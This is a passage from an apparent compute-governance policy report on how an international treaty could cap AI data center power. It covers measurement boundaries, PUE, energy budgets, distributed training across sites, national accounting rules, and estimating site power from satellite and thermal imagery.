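Most large sites already have the meters, because calculating PUE requires measuring IT load. GB 40879 requires energy meters of accuracy grade 1, which allows an error of about 1 percent, and it describes a test that foreign inspectors could borrow. An operator measures total power and IT power continuously for at least 12 hours in each of several outdoor temperature ranges. The annual figure is the average of these results, weighted by the share of the year that local temperatures fall in each range. To keep its efficiency grade, a site must also have a measured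 PUE below 1.05 times the design value. Inspectors could therefore visit a few times in different seasons instead of staying permanently, though an operator who knew the dates could prepare for the visits.

Chinese officials already carry out energy inspections at data centers. A notice from Shanghai's economic commission, 上海市经济信息化委 (2026), includes computing sites with more than 800 standard racks in this year's inspections. Letting in another country's inspectors is a much bigger concession.

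A cap on IT power also has loopholes. GB 40879 counts servers, storage, switches and control terminals as IT equipment, so an operator could free up power for AI chips by moving storage and ordinary servers to a building that the cap does not cover. Switching from fans to liquid cooling could also free up power. Fans inside a server run on the server's power supply and so count as IT load, but the standard classes chip-level cooling equipment as part of the cooling system, which the cap does not cover.

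### Measuring the chips

Of the three, chip power tracks compute most closely but is the hardest to check. Outsiders can't see it, and the readings come from sensors in hardware the operator controls. The alternative is to count chips and multiply by their rated power. Epoch AI did this for the whole industry, multiplying by a further 2.5 to cover everything besides the chips, and estimated that the AI chips sold through 2025 would need about 30 GW if they all ran at full power. The ratings are maximums, so actual use is lower. The larger problem for a treaty is that this method requires a chip inventory, and a party with a trustworthy inventory can calculate compute directly instead of using power as a proxy.

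A cap on chip power also leaves out the equipment that connects the chips. CloudMatrix's optical modules draw perhaps a sixth of the system's power, and under such a cap Huawei could add more of them without using any of its allowance. A cap on facility power or IT load would include them.

### The base case at the grid connection

Converting the base case from IT load to facility power requires a PUE for each side. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for other operators. Epoch AI based these values on Google's PUE of 1.09, an Uptime Institute average of 1.44 for sites of 30 MW or more, and SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.35 for a typical rented site with Nvidia chips. It expects peak PUE to be slightly higher than average PUE.

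Other PUE averages differ widely, partly because they cover different sites. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 1.52 when each facility counts equally. *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (Uptime Institute, 2026) weights the same survey by capacity and gets 1.36, because the big new sites are more efficient. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 2026) modeled an average of 1.145 for U.S. sites that house AI equipment.

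With Epoch AI's defaults, 100 MW of facility power supports 83 MW of IT load at the Nvidia site and 71 MW at the Huawei site. The Nvidia site peaks at 103 exaFLOP/s and the Huawei site at 38, so Nvidia's advantage is 2.7 times at equal facility power, compared with 2.3 times at equal IT load.

A PUE of 1.4 may be too high for Huawei, though. SESEC's *China's First national Standard for Green Data Center Evaluation Unveiled* gives about 1.4 as the Chinese average in 2023, which includes old sites. Judge reported that Chinese rules call for a PUE below 1.3 at large new data centers and 1.25 or lower at new or retrofitted sites in national hubs, one of which includes Horinger. The plan for 2026 to 2030 tightens these limits to 1.25 and 1.2, according to Industry Asia Pacific's *Rystad Energy forecasts massive growth for China data center capacity*. Survey data suggest that operators can meet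 such rules. Dietrich and Donnellan (2025), in *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size*, found that 78 percent of the Chinese sites in their sample had a PUE below 1.5, the best result of any region, though Judge cautioned that few Chinese operators had responded.

These figures are annual averages, but a cap in megawatts depends on the peak. Still, a new site in a cold part of China could plausibly have a lower peak PUE than a rented American site with air-cooled chillers. The table gives the base case for four combinations.

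| PUE, Nvidia side | PUE, Huawei side | Nvidia compute from 100 MW | Huawei compute from 100 MW | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 103 exaFLOP/s | 38 exaFLOP/s | 2.7 |
| 1.2 | 1.25 | 103 exaFLOP/s | 43 exaFLOP/s | 2.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 89 exaFLOP/s | 38 exaFLOP/s | 2.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.25 | 89 exaFLOP/s | 43 exaFLOP/s | 2.1 |

PUE therefore moves the ratio by less than 20 percent in either direction, a small distortion to accept for a boundary that outsiders can check. Negotiators could reduce the distortion by using each site's own PUE, but national averages would not help much. Donnellan and colleagues warned that PUE works poorly for comparing a few different sites, though it works for following one site over time or for large samples.

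### Capacity, peak draw or annual energy

The time period of measurement can matter more than the boundary. A treaty could limit the power a site is able to draw, the most it actually draws, or the energy it uses in a year.

A facility's power capacity is the easiest measure to check, because transformers and cooling equipment stay in place whether or not the site is busy. But capacity overstates use. Smith and colleagues estimated that data centers use only around half of their grid-connection capacity, because operators keep spare equipment for failures and maintenance, although they noted that the evidence for this is limited. They also described an industry effort to use more of that capacity. A cap on connection capacity would let an operator nearly double its power draw by giving up redundancy.

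A limit on peak draw avoids this problem but requires continuous metering. The treaty would have to define "peak" as the highest second, quarter-hour or day. The operator could still install more chips than the limit allows and throttle them, leaving spare hardware it could use if it abandoned the treaty.

An annual energy budget allows even more spare hardware, and the amount depends on what the site does. Smith and colleagues assumed that AI servers are busy 80 percent of the time when training models and will be busy about 20 percent of the time when running finished ones in 2030. Idle servers draw 20 percent of their rated power. If busy servers draw their full rated power, average draw follows:

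> average draw = busy share × 100% + idle share × 20%

A training site would average 84 percent of its maximum power, and a site that runs finished models would average 36 percent. Some industry experts told Smith and colleagues that idle servers draw more than 20 percent, so Smith and colleagues also modeled servers that draw 30 percent when idle and are busy 30 percent of the time, which average 51 percent. Judge reported that China wants its data centers to use 60 percent of their power capacity. The table shows how much IT capacity an operator could build at each of these averages under an illustrative budget of 876,000 MWh a year, equal to 100 MW running constantly.

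| Use of the site | Average draw, share of maximum | IT capacity the budget allows |
|---|---|---|
| Training models | 84% | 119 MW |
| China's target for data centers | 60% | 167 MW |
| Running finished models, high case | 51% | 196 MW |
| Running finished models | 36% | 278 MW |

Busy servers often draw less than their rating, so the real capacities could be higher.

If the operator of the 278 MW site switched it to training, the site, filled with GB200 racks, would finish a run of 10^26 operations in a little over eight days at 40 percent utilization, compared with 23 days for a 100 MW site. The run would use about 56,000 MWh, or 6 percent of the annual budget. A monthly budget of 73,000 MWh would also permit it if the operator then shut down most of the site until the month ended, but a weekly budget of 16,800 MWh would prevent a run this fast. A treaty meant to slow large training runs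 should therefore cap capacity or peak draw, or set its energy budget over a week or less. An annual budget could work for a treaty meant to limit the total amount of AI work.

### Sites that also run ordinary cloud services

Many data centers run AI alongside email, databases and websites. Smith and colleagues projected that AI servers will use 55 percent of U.S. data center electricity in 2030. For China, Industry Asia Pacific reports a forecast that AI and other high-performance computing will make up 48 percent of capacity by the end of the decade. A cap on all data center power would be simpler to enforce, but it would restrict about as much ordinary computing as AI.

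Separating the two takes more meters. The ISO/IEC amendment covers the similar case of a data center that shares a building with offices. The operator may count the data center alone only if meters separate its use of every shared system. Otherwise, the whole building counts. The 2026 edition adds a PUE variant for such buildings and keeps another, partial PUE, for zones within a data center. The same default applied to AI would give operators a reason to install the meters themselves, since any load they could not separate would count toward their cap.

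Shared cooling makes it hard to determine how much of a site's power goes to AI. For example, a site might have 60 MW of AI servers in a liquid-cooled hall with a PUE of 1.1 and 40 MW of ordinary servers in an older hall with a PUE of 1.5, and would draw 126 MW in total. Metering each hall's cooling separately would attribute 66 MW to AI, while dividing the cooling in proportion to IT load would attribute about 76 MW. The difference of about 10 MW is roughly the size of the smallest site that satellites reliably detect.

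An operator could also replace ordinary servers with AI servers without changing the site's total power draw. Meters on individual racks would detect some of these replacements, because AI racks draw far more power. Donnellan and colleagues found that the most common rack density is still 4 to 5 kW, while a GB200 rack draws 145 kW. They also found that AI training and scientific computing are the main reasons operators install racks above 50 kW.

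A threshold of 50 kW would nevertheless miss CloudMatrix. The system draws 559 kW across 16 racks, an average of 35 kW each, and even if the 12 compute racks drew all of it, each would draw less than 47 kW. The 20 kW threshold in Sanders's bill would catch those racks, but it would also catch ordinary ones, since business software such as databases accounts for most of the densest installations below 50 kW. In that range, an inspector could not tell a Huawei AI rack from one running a bank's database by power draw alone and would have to open the cabinet.

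## Choosing what to cap: single facilities or a whole country

After deciding where on a site to measure power, drafters have to decide which sites the limit covers. A facility threshold prohibits or regulates any site above a set number of megawatts. A national budget limits the combined power of all the AI sites that count toward one country, whatever their size, and drafters could state it in megawatts or megawatt-hours. Sanders's moratorium bill uses a facility threshold, while Wenger's plan combines a national limit on new capacity with a threshold for declaring sites.

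### What each design limits

Drafters would choose a facility threshold mainly to prevent very large training runs. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange results, which is easiest when they share a building or campus. The largest runs have therefore usually needed very large sites. On the base-case figures, a run of 10^27 operations, the most that Miotti and Aguirre would allow, takes 100 days at 40 percent utilization on about 230 MW of Nvidia GB200 systems or 540 MW of Huawei CloudMatrix systems. With each site capped at 200 MW of IT load, the same run would take about 117 days on the Nvidia systems and 270 days on the Huawei systems. At 20 MW, the Nvidia site would need more than three years.

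Companies also use AI chips to run experiments, generate training data and serve users, and they can do much of this at sites too small for a facility threshold to cover. Epoch AI estimates the power demand of all the AI chips sold through 2025 at about 30 GW. At the end of that year the largest AI data center, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 626 MW of IT load. At a PUE of 1.2, that is about 750 MW of facility power, or 2.5 percent of the total.

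A national budget would cover all of this work. On its own it would not prevent a large training run, because a government could devote its whole allowance to one. A country with 1 GW of IT load, all GB200 systems, could complete about 4 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. To rule out a run of 10^27 operations in that time, the budget would have to be below 230 MW, a quarter of the IT load of one existing site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis.

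Any fixed number of megawatts would also soon be out of date. Epoch AI found that the record IT load at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record rose slightly more slowly than that trend between August 2024, when it was 237 MW, and this autumn, when New Carlisle reached 1,037 MW. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects 2,263 MW at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin in 2028. According to Epoch AI, the record for compute at one site has doubled faster, every seven months, because newer chips do more per watt. Colossus 2 now holds that record, with 36 percent more compute than New Carlisle (measured at 8 bits) on 946 MW, by Epoch AI's figures. A threshold of 1,000 MW would therefore cover New Carlisle but exempt Colossus 2.

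National totals are growing too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, while Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40 percent a year. Together these rates imply that the power needed for each quarter's new chips grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year, so how tight a power budget is would depend heavily on its baseline year.

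### Splitting one run across several sites

An operator could try to get around a facility threshold by splitting a training run among sites that each fall below it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025) works through an extreme case, a 10 GW run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site is near an existing gas power plant with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and a 4,800 km fiber-optic network connects the sites. Together they would hold about 51,000 GB200 racks. At 30 percent utilization in FP8, they would complete 5 × 10^28 operations in 100 days, about 100 times as many as the largest known run at the time.

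In the scheme that Epoch AI modeled, every site keeps a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of training text. The sites then combine their results and all apply the same update. The network has to be fast enough that this exchange doesn't leave the chips waiting. Epoch AI assumed a batch takes about 5 seconds to process and allowed a quarter of a second, or 5 percent, for the exchange. A signal takes about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and sending the updates for a model of 72 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes another 190 milliseconds at 6 petabits per second. The total is within the limit, so splitting the run would add at most five days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

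No one has built such a system. Epoch AI assumed a connection between neighboring sites with 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable, and had to extrapolate the batch size from much smaller runs. It also expected companies to prefer single campuses up to about a gigawatt, because a distributed system has more points of failure and needs more permits. Smaller versions exist. Scher and Thiergart noted that Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two sites 1,000 km apart.

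If the cost estimate is even roughly right, a high threshold would barely slow a determined developer. The 23 sites in Epoch AI's example draw 10 GW together, but each falls below both a threshold of 800 MW of facility power and Wenger's one-gigawatt line for declaration. A threshold of 300 MW would cover all of them. To stay under a lower threshold, a developer would need more sites. Epoch AI thought a run could be spread over more than 1,000 sites, averaging about 10 MW each, but only with different methods and for little benefit "except perhaps for concealing them".

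A treaty could instead count linked sites as one facility, but even defining a site takes judgment. Epoch AI groups buildings that have the same owner or operator and are less than about 10 km apart, whether or not a network joins them. For example, it lists Google's Omaha-area data centers in Papillion (237 MW), Omaha (158 MW) and eastern Council Bluffs (158 MW) as separate sites. A 250 MW threshold would cover none of them, although they total 553 MW.

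Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, were less worried about developers splitting training across sites. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they said that only around a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a frontier model, even across several locations, so a government can watch the owners. Laying the fiber would also take large, easily visible construction projects. These checks work well when a government regulates its own companies, but less well under a treaty, where the government may be the one hiding the sites.

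The argument about fiber also depends on how much data the sites need to exchange. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training across a few large data centers from training across many small clusters that communicate little, and concludes that it is unclear how far the low-communication methods can keep up with the frontier. Rahman (2026) found in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that limiting cluster size alone does not prevent large distributed runs, and also recommended chip registries and memory limits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares splitting up training in this way to splitting bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit.

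Splitting gives no advantage under a national budget, because the megawatts count wherever they are. The difficulty there is finding all the sites.

### The smallest site that power can reveal

Measuring power from outside would not single out a cluster at MIRI's monitoring threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, because a shop or a small office building can draw as much. At 1 kW per chip, the cluster would draw about 16 kW. Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 700 watts, or 11 kW for sixteen without the rest of the server. Scher and Thiergart put 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, which works out to 19 kW for sixteen, about as much as 18 American homes use. At the base-case efficiencies, the same compute takes about 13 kW on GB200 hardware and 30 kW on CloudMatrix.

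The next table converts possible site limits into compute at 1 kW per H100-equivalent. The third column assumes 40 percent utilization in BF16. The counts and most of the descriptions come from Koopmanschap and Barten, who based the counts on a 2023 survey of data centers of all kinds.

| Site limit | H100-equivalents | Operations in 100 days | Data centers above this size | How it looks from outside |
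|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 100,000 | 3.4 × 10^26 | n/a | Difficult to conceal |
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 3.4 × 10^25 | 335 to 1,325 | Mostly detectable unless deliberately hidden |
| 1 MW | 1,000 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1,325 to 30,000 | Similar to a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse |
| 100 kW | 100 | 3.4 × 10^23 | 10,000 to 30,000 | Fits in a 12-meter container |
| 16 kW | 16 | 5.5 × 10^22 | n/a | No distinguishing sign |

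Measuring power from outside could be enough to enforce a limit of about 10 MW per site if operators do not deliberately hide their sites, or nearer 100 MW if they do. The 10 MW figure comes from a small test of an image classifier, which found every data center in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below it.

A limit of 10 MW cannot enforce MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 operations, because a 1 MW site reaches that total in about a month. A power limit can help enforce a ceiling of 10^27 operations, which requires a much larger site, provided the treaty also deals with splitting the work among smaller sites.

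A higher power threshold is easier to police but covers fewer sites. Even a 100 MW threshold would apply to many, since Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals above that size worldwide in the first half of 2026. A 10 MW threshold would bring in hundreds more existing sites, and inspectors would have to rule out most of them because they have no AI chips.

### Adding up a national total

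Small hidden sites matter less under a national power budget than under a threshold for single facilities. Scher and Thiergart described a run that needs 100,000 H100s split among 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, making it too small for satellites to find reliably. Scher and Thiergart thought a state would accept paying 30 percent more for this arrangement than for a single site. Together the sites would draw about 120 MW, or 0.4 percent of the 30 GW that the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025. An error of that size could be tolerable if the budget were meant to slow AI work in general, but if it were meant to prevent one large run, those 20 sites could be the entire violation.

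Most of the uncertainty in a national total comes from larger sites that nobody has cataloged. Epoch AI's public database, built from satellite images, permits and company statements, lists 96 AI data centers with a combined 15.1 GW of IT load and 19.6 GW of facility power. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covers 46 percent of global AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. If it covers the same share of power, the world's AI data centers have about 43 GW of facility power, with an interval of 25 to 65 GW. The low end is below the estimate for the end of 2025. The true total may well be above 43 GW, because Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, and older chips tend to use more power for the same compute.

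An observer with only public data could therefore be wrong about the global total by tens of gigawatts. The error for a single country could be proportionally larger. Most sites in the database are in the United States, and Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 MW are harder to find and can add up. Epoch AI also often doesn't know who uses a site.

The sites missing from the database are not necessarily secret. In late 2025 it covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15 percent of global compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with 44 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The ten sites added since then have raised coverage by only two percentage points, partly because companies keep installing new chips elsewhere. An intelligence agency with better satellites and more staff would presumably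 find more sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten also assume that countries would declare most of their existing capacity when they join a treaty. Each side would then compare the other's list with what it can see, and a single large undeclared site would be enough to show a breach. Detecting a breach spread across many modest sites would require a reliable total, and the estimate for each site would have its own error.

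AI chips are easier to trace to their owners than to their locations, which is one reason to consider counting by owner. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's summary, Epoch AI's data tied 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them, but its catalog of sites accounted for only 15 percent of the chips.

### Sites abroad

A national budget needs a rule for data centers that a country's companies run abroad. Territorial accounting counts a site toward the country where it stands, while ownership accounting counts it toward the home country of the company that owns or operates it. International law recognizes a basis for each. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that a state can claim jurisdiction over conduct on its territory and over its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad.

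Counting data centers by owner rather than by location would move a lot of capacity between countries. Richardson and colleagues collected 775 data center projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion, through the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by investment value, and 56 percent by value among projects that reports linked to AI. Chinese companies operated 5 percent by value, including projects inside China, though Richardson and colleagues warn that poor data probably makes this figure too low. Counting by owner would therefore add more to the American total than to the Chinese one, and each side would weigh this in negotiations. These shares cover planned and existing investment in data centers of all kinds, so they are only a rough guide to electric power for AI.

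Four foreign sites in Epoch AI's data show how the rules differ. The Malaysian figure is the current estimate, and the others are from 2025.

| Site | Host country | IT load | Owner listed | User listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | 473 MW | none | none |
| Google Waltham Cross | United Kingdom | 88 MW | Google | Google DeepMind |
| CoreWeave Norway | Norway | 42 MW | CoreWeave | OpenAI |
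| Oracle Batam | Indonesia | 33 MW | Oracle | none |

If the United States and China were the only signatories to a treaty with territorial accounting, none of these sites would count toward either country's budget, and companies could avoid the limit by building in a third country. Ownership accounting would add 163 MW to the American total but would not settle how to treat the Malaysian site, the fifth largest AI data center that Epoch AI tracks.

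Territorial accounting is easier to check than ownership accounting. Satellite images show where a site is, and the host government can send inspectors or cut off the power. Ownership accounting relies on corporate records, and Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects they studied, or 36 percent by value. They also cautioned that a legal claim over a company does not guarantee control of its data centers abroad, because that control depends on enforcement power and the company's cooperation.

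The two rules can be combined without counting any site twice. A site could count toward the host country's cap if the host has signed the treaty, and otherwise toward the cap of the operator's home country. Under a treaty between the United States and China, a Chinese-run site in Texas and an American-run site in Norway would both count toward the American cap. The remaining gap is rented capacity. If a Chinese or American developer leased chips in Malaysia from a Singapore-based company, the site would count toward neither the Chinese nor the American cap. Closing that gap would require counting by user, but the contracts that show who uses a data center are often secret.

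## Estimating a data center's power from satellite and thermal images

An estimate of a country's total data center power is only as reliable as the estimates for individual sites, which observers often have to make from outside. The best-developed method starts with a site's cooling equipment. Operators install enough to handle the heat produced at the site's maximum planned power, and at most large AI sites much of this equipment is outdoors, where satellites can photograph it.

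Visible-light satellite images show a data center's installed cooling, which indicates how much power the site could use. Epoch AI has published a procedure for estimating megawatts from these images. Thermal infrared images indicate what is running, because they show how warm the site's surfaces are, but nobody seems to have published a tested procedure for estimating a data center's power from them.

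### Counting fans

Companies often disclose little about their data centers' power, so Epoch AI has used cooling to estimate it. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher there, called cooling "a very useful clue" in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

An analyst first has to establish that a building is a data center. Epoch AI looks for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and a substation. Warehouses and factories can be just as large but rarely have all three. In China the substation is often inside a building of its own, so only its cables are visible.

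The analyst then identifies the type of cooling, which takes images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters per pixel or finer. Epoch AI's examples include three types:

- An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration machine in a box with many small fans on top. Those at Abilene, OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas, have 24 fans each.
- A cooling tower passes warm water through moving air, and the water that evaporates carries heat away. Its fans are few and several meters across.
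- An air-cooled condenser, or dry cooler, blows air over sealed pipes and evaporates nothing. Its fans can be as large as a cooling tower's.

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each unit with a regression, a formula it fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The inputs are the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. Two more steps lead from cooling to power:

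> IT load = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
>
> facility power = IT load × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lights, so the cooling capacity falls between the IT load and the facility power. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* attributes 60 to 80 percent of a typical site's non-IT electricity to cooling and the rest to electrical losses, lighting and offices. At a site with 100 MW of IT load and a PUE of 1.4, the rest would be 8 to 16 MW, which implies a cooling overhead of about 1.08 to 1.16. Epoch AI has two default values for peak PUE, 1.2 and 1.4, and choosing the wrong one changes the estimated facility power by about 17 percent.

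Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, shows the first step at its best. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at one building, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The regression gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document gives the same towers' capacity as a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute corresponds to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

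> 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The regression was off by less than 1 percent. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the SemiAnalysis shares suggest a cooling overhead of about 1.06, so these towers could serve roughly 200 MW of IT load, or about 240 MW of total facility power.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the IT load of each building on the campus at 79 MW, about 40 percent of what seven such towers could serve. The permit therefore confirms the towers' rating but not the building's load. Google may have installed spare towers, sized them for the most humid days of summer or left room for denser hardware, and a photograph can't distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for a treaty because an operator with that much spare cooling could add computers without adding fans.

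### How accurate the estimates are

Epoch AI's cooling estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of reference values based on other evidence, such as the number of chips at a site. In the two cases where it obtained a site's true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. The 77 to 118 percent range probably understates the error at a new site, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data after finding larger errors. It expects 80 percent of its IT load estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means an 80 percent chance that the true load is between 71 and 140 MW.

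Much of the uncertainty comes from how operators run their equipment. A faster fan removes more heat, and a satellite image doesn't show how fast a fan is spinning. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be as little as half the estimate or as much as twice it, although Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing allowed a further check at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, figures in the filing add up to about 830 MW of server power by June 2026, which Epoch AI converts to 946 MW of IT load. The estimate from the cooling equipment was about 850 MW, 10 percent below the converted figure, and the estimate from the gas turbines that power the site was about 900 MW. The estimates agree well with the filing, but the test was not blind because the analysts already knew the company's figures.

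Epoch AI had six sources for the facility power of each building at Abilene. Some were direct reports of power capacity, and others were estimates based on cooling equipment or chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI judged 147 MW the most trustworthy. The highest was 37 percent above the lowest, even though Abilene is one of the best-documented AI sites in the world. SynMax, a company that sells energy data, gave a lower figure of 120 MW per building. If that refers to IT load, it corresponds to 144 to 168 MW of facility power, which is within the range of the other six.

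Errors of this size matter less for a national total, provided they are independent. Suppose an observer estimates 20 sites of equal size, and each estimate has Epoch AI's 80 percent chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Overestimates and underestimates would partly cancel, and the total would be within about 8 percent of the truth four times out of five. Errors that the sites share would not cancel. If one company used the same unusual cooling design at all its sites, an analyst who misread it would be wrong in the same direction at each one.

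### Where the method fails

Misidentifying cooling equipment can cause large errors in power estimates. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI at first mistook the fans of air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now estimates the site's IT load at 369 MW, about a quarter of the mistaken figure.

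Fans of similar size can remove very different amounts of heat, so it is easy to misjudge a data center's power from above. According to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure*, Fairwater has a sealed cooling loop with 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across. These fans are slightly larger than the ones in Omaha, but if they serve most of Fairwater's 369 MW, each removes only about 2 MW of heat. An Omaha fan is rated at 15 MW because the cooling there evaporates water, which removes much more heat than blowing air over a pipe.

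Analysts will have to make this distinction more often. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that at least six of the seven American sites in OpenAI's Stargate project will use closed loops that do not evaporate water, partly to answer public concern about water use. Epoch AI caught its mistake about Fairwater because the resulting estimate was absurd, but a twofold error might have looked reasonable. It has since learned to recognize Fairwater's equipment.

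Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data center, which has no obvious cooling fans outside to count but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips draw more power in the same space, but a government that wanted to hide capacity could accept a lower power density. It could also cool a site with lake or sea water.

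### Comparing images with company announcements

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined how much visible-light images reveal at two sites. Its author had contributed to Epoch AI's database, so the study is not fully independent of Epoch AI's work.

The first site was under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna had announced 20 data halls of 5 MW each. Khazna said in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free image with 10-meter pixels, taken a day earlier, confirmed this. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from that month showed that the foundations were unfinished, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had first promised an opening by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it had moved the initial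 phase to December 2026. Analysts could therefore use images to correct an official timeline by several months, but the 100 MW total came from the company.

The other site was Colossus 1, an older SpaceXAI data center in Memphis. The local utility had published the planned capacity of one substation, 150 MW, and a later image showed another of about the same size. The study estimated that the second would also supply about 150 MW, which was consistent with the utility's later statements. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from roughly 200 to 500 MW, while the published expectation was 300 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now lists 340 MW of IT load. Aerial photographs from April 2025 also showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although local officials had offered permits for 15. The company later began removing the extra ones.

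The Federation of American Scientists was responding to Heim and Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that satellite images had limited value for tracking computing power because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a data center has, what type they are or how much power they use. Heim and Pilz have been right about the chips so far, since no image shows what is inside a finished building. Epoch AI infers the chips mainly from company statements and records of who bought which chips and when. Images taken during construction may show how an operator plans to arrange the racks, but not what will go in them.

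Heim and Pilz were partly right about power. Later work shows that images can usually reveal more than they suggested, giving a large site's capacity to within a factor of 1.4, but consumption is harder to estimate. The Federation of American Scientists concluded that visible images are better for following construction than operation, because little changes outside a data center once it is finished. It limited its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and doubted that analysts could find them from scratch.

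### Telling whether a site is running

To enforce a limit on peak draw or annual energy, an observer has to know how much power a site is using, and visible images contain a few clues. A satellite's camera records different colors at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves colored fringes in the picture. At Huawei's Horinger site, Epoch AI used these fringes to judge that three buildings had started up, in June 2025, May 2026 and August 2026. In March 2026, water vapor above some of the first building's cooling towers suggested that it was still running, while the second building had no vapor and a crane still stood over it.

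Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* also uses snow to judge which chillers were running at Alibaba's data center in Zhangbei, north of Beijing. In a December 2025 image, snow lay in the fan openings of some chillers. Warm air from a working chiller would have melted it, so Epoch AI concluded that those units were off.

These signs show that equipment is on but not how much power it uses, and an operator could leave some fans running in a nearly empty building. Epoch AI therefore needed other data to estimate power use at Horinger. It multiplied the buildings' capacity by the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding development zone, about 76 percent, to get 170 MW. The buildings' own occupancy could differ from the zone's, and if all their racks were in use, the estimate would rise by 54 MW to about 224 MW.

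The estimates also rely on few images. Epoch AI has seven high-resolution images of Horinger taken since 2023 and two of Zhangbei. Commercial images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each. An intelligence agency could take many more, which would help it date a building's start but would not show how full the building is.

### What thermal images show

SatVu, a British company, makes the sharpest commercial thermal images of data centers, with pixels 3.5 meters across. In December 2025 it released an image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, that showed heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards (SatVu, 2025). An analyst can see from the image which parts of the site were active when the satellite passed. SatVu published no estimate of the site's power. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, a Space.com article on the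 image, gives 700 MW as the reported consumption of a mine in the same town, but SatVu did not say which facility it had photographed.

In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026), SatVu offers investors a way to learn when a site starts up, sometimes days or weeks before its owner announces it. One image covers 16 square kilometers, enough for a whole campus. SatVu also advertised oversight that works "regardless of weather", but no thermal camera in orbit can provide this because clouds block infrared light. The company had no working satellite at the time. According to Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*, the Rockdale image came from HotSat-1, whose camera later failed. Its successor, HotSat-2, reached orbit on March 30, 2026, and SatVu eventually wants enough satellites to revisit a site 20 times a day.

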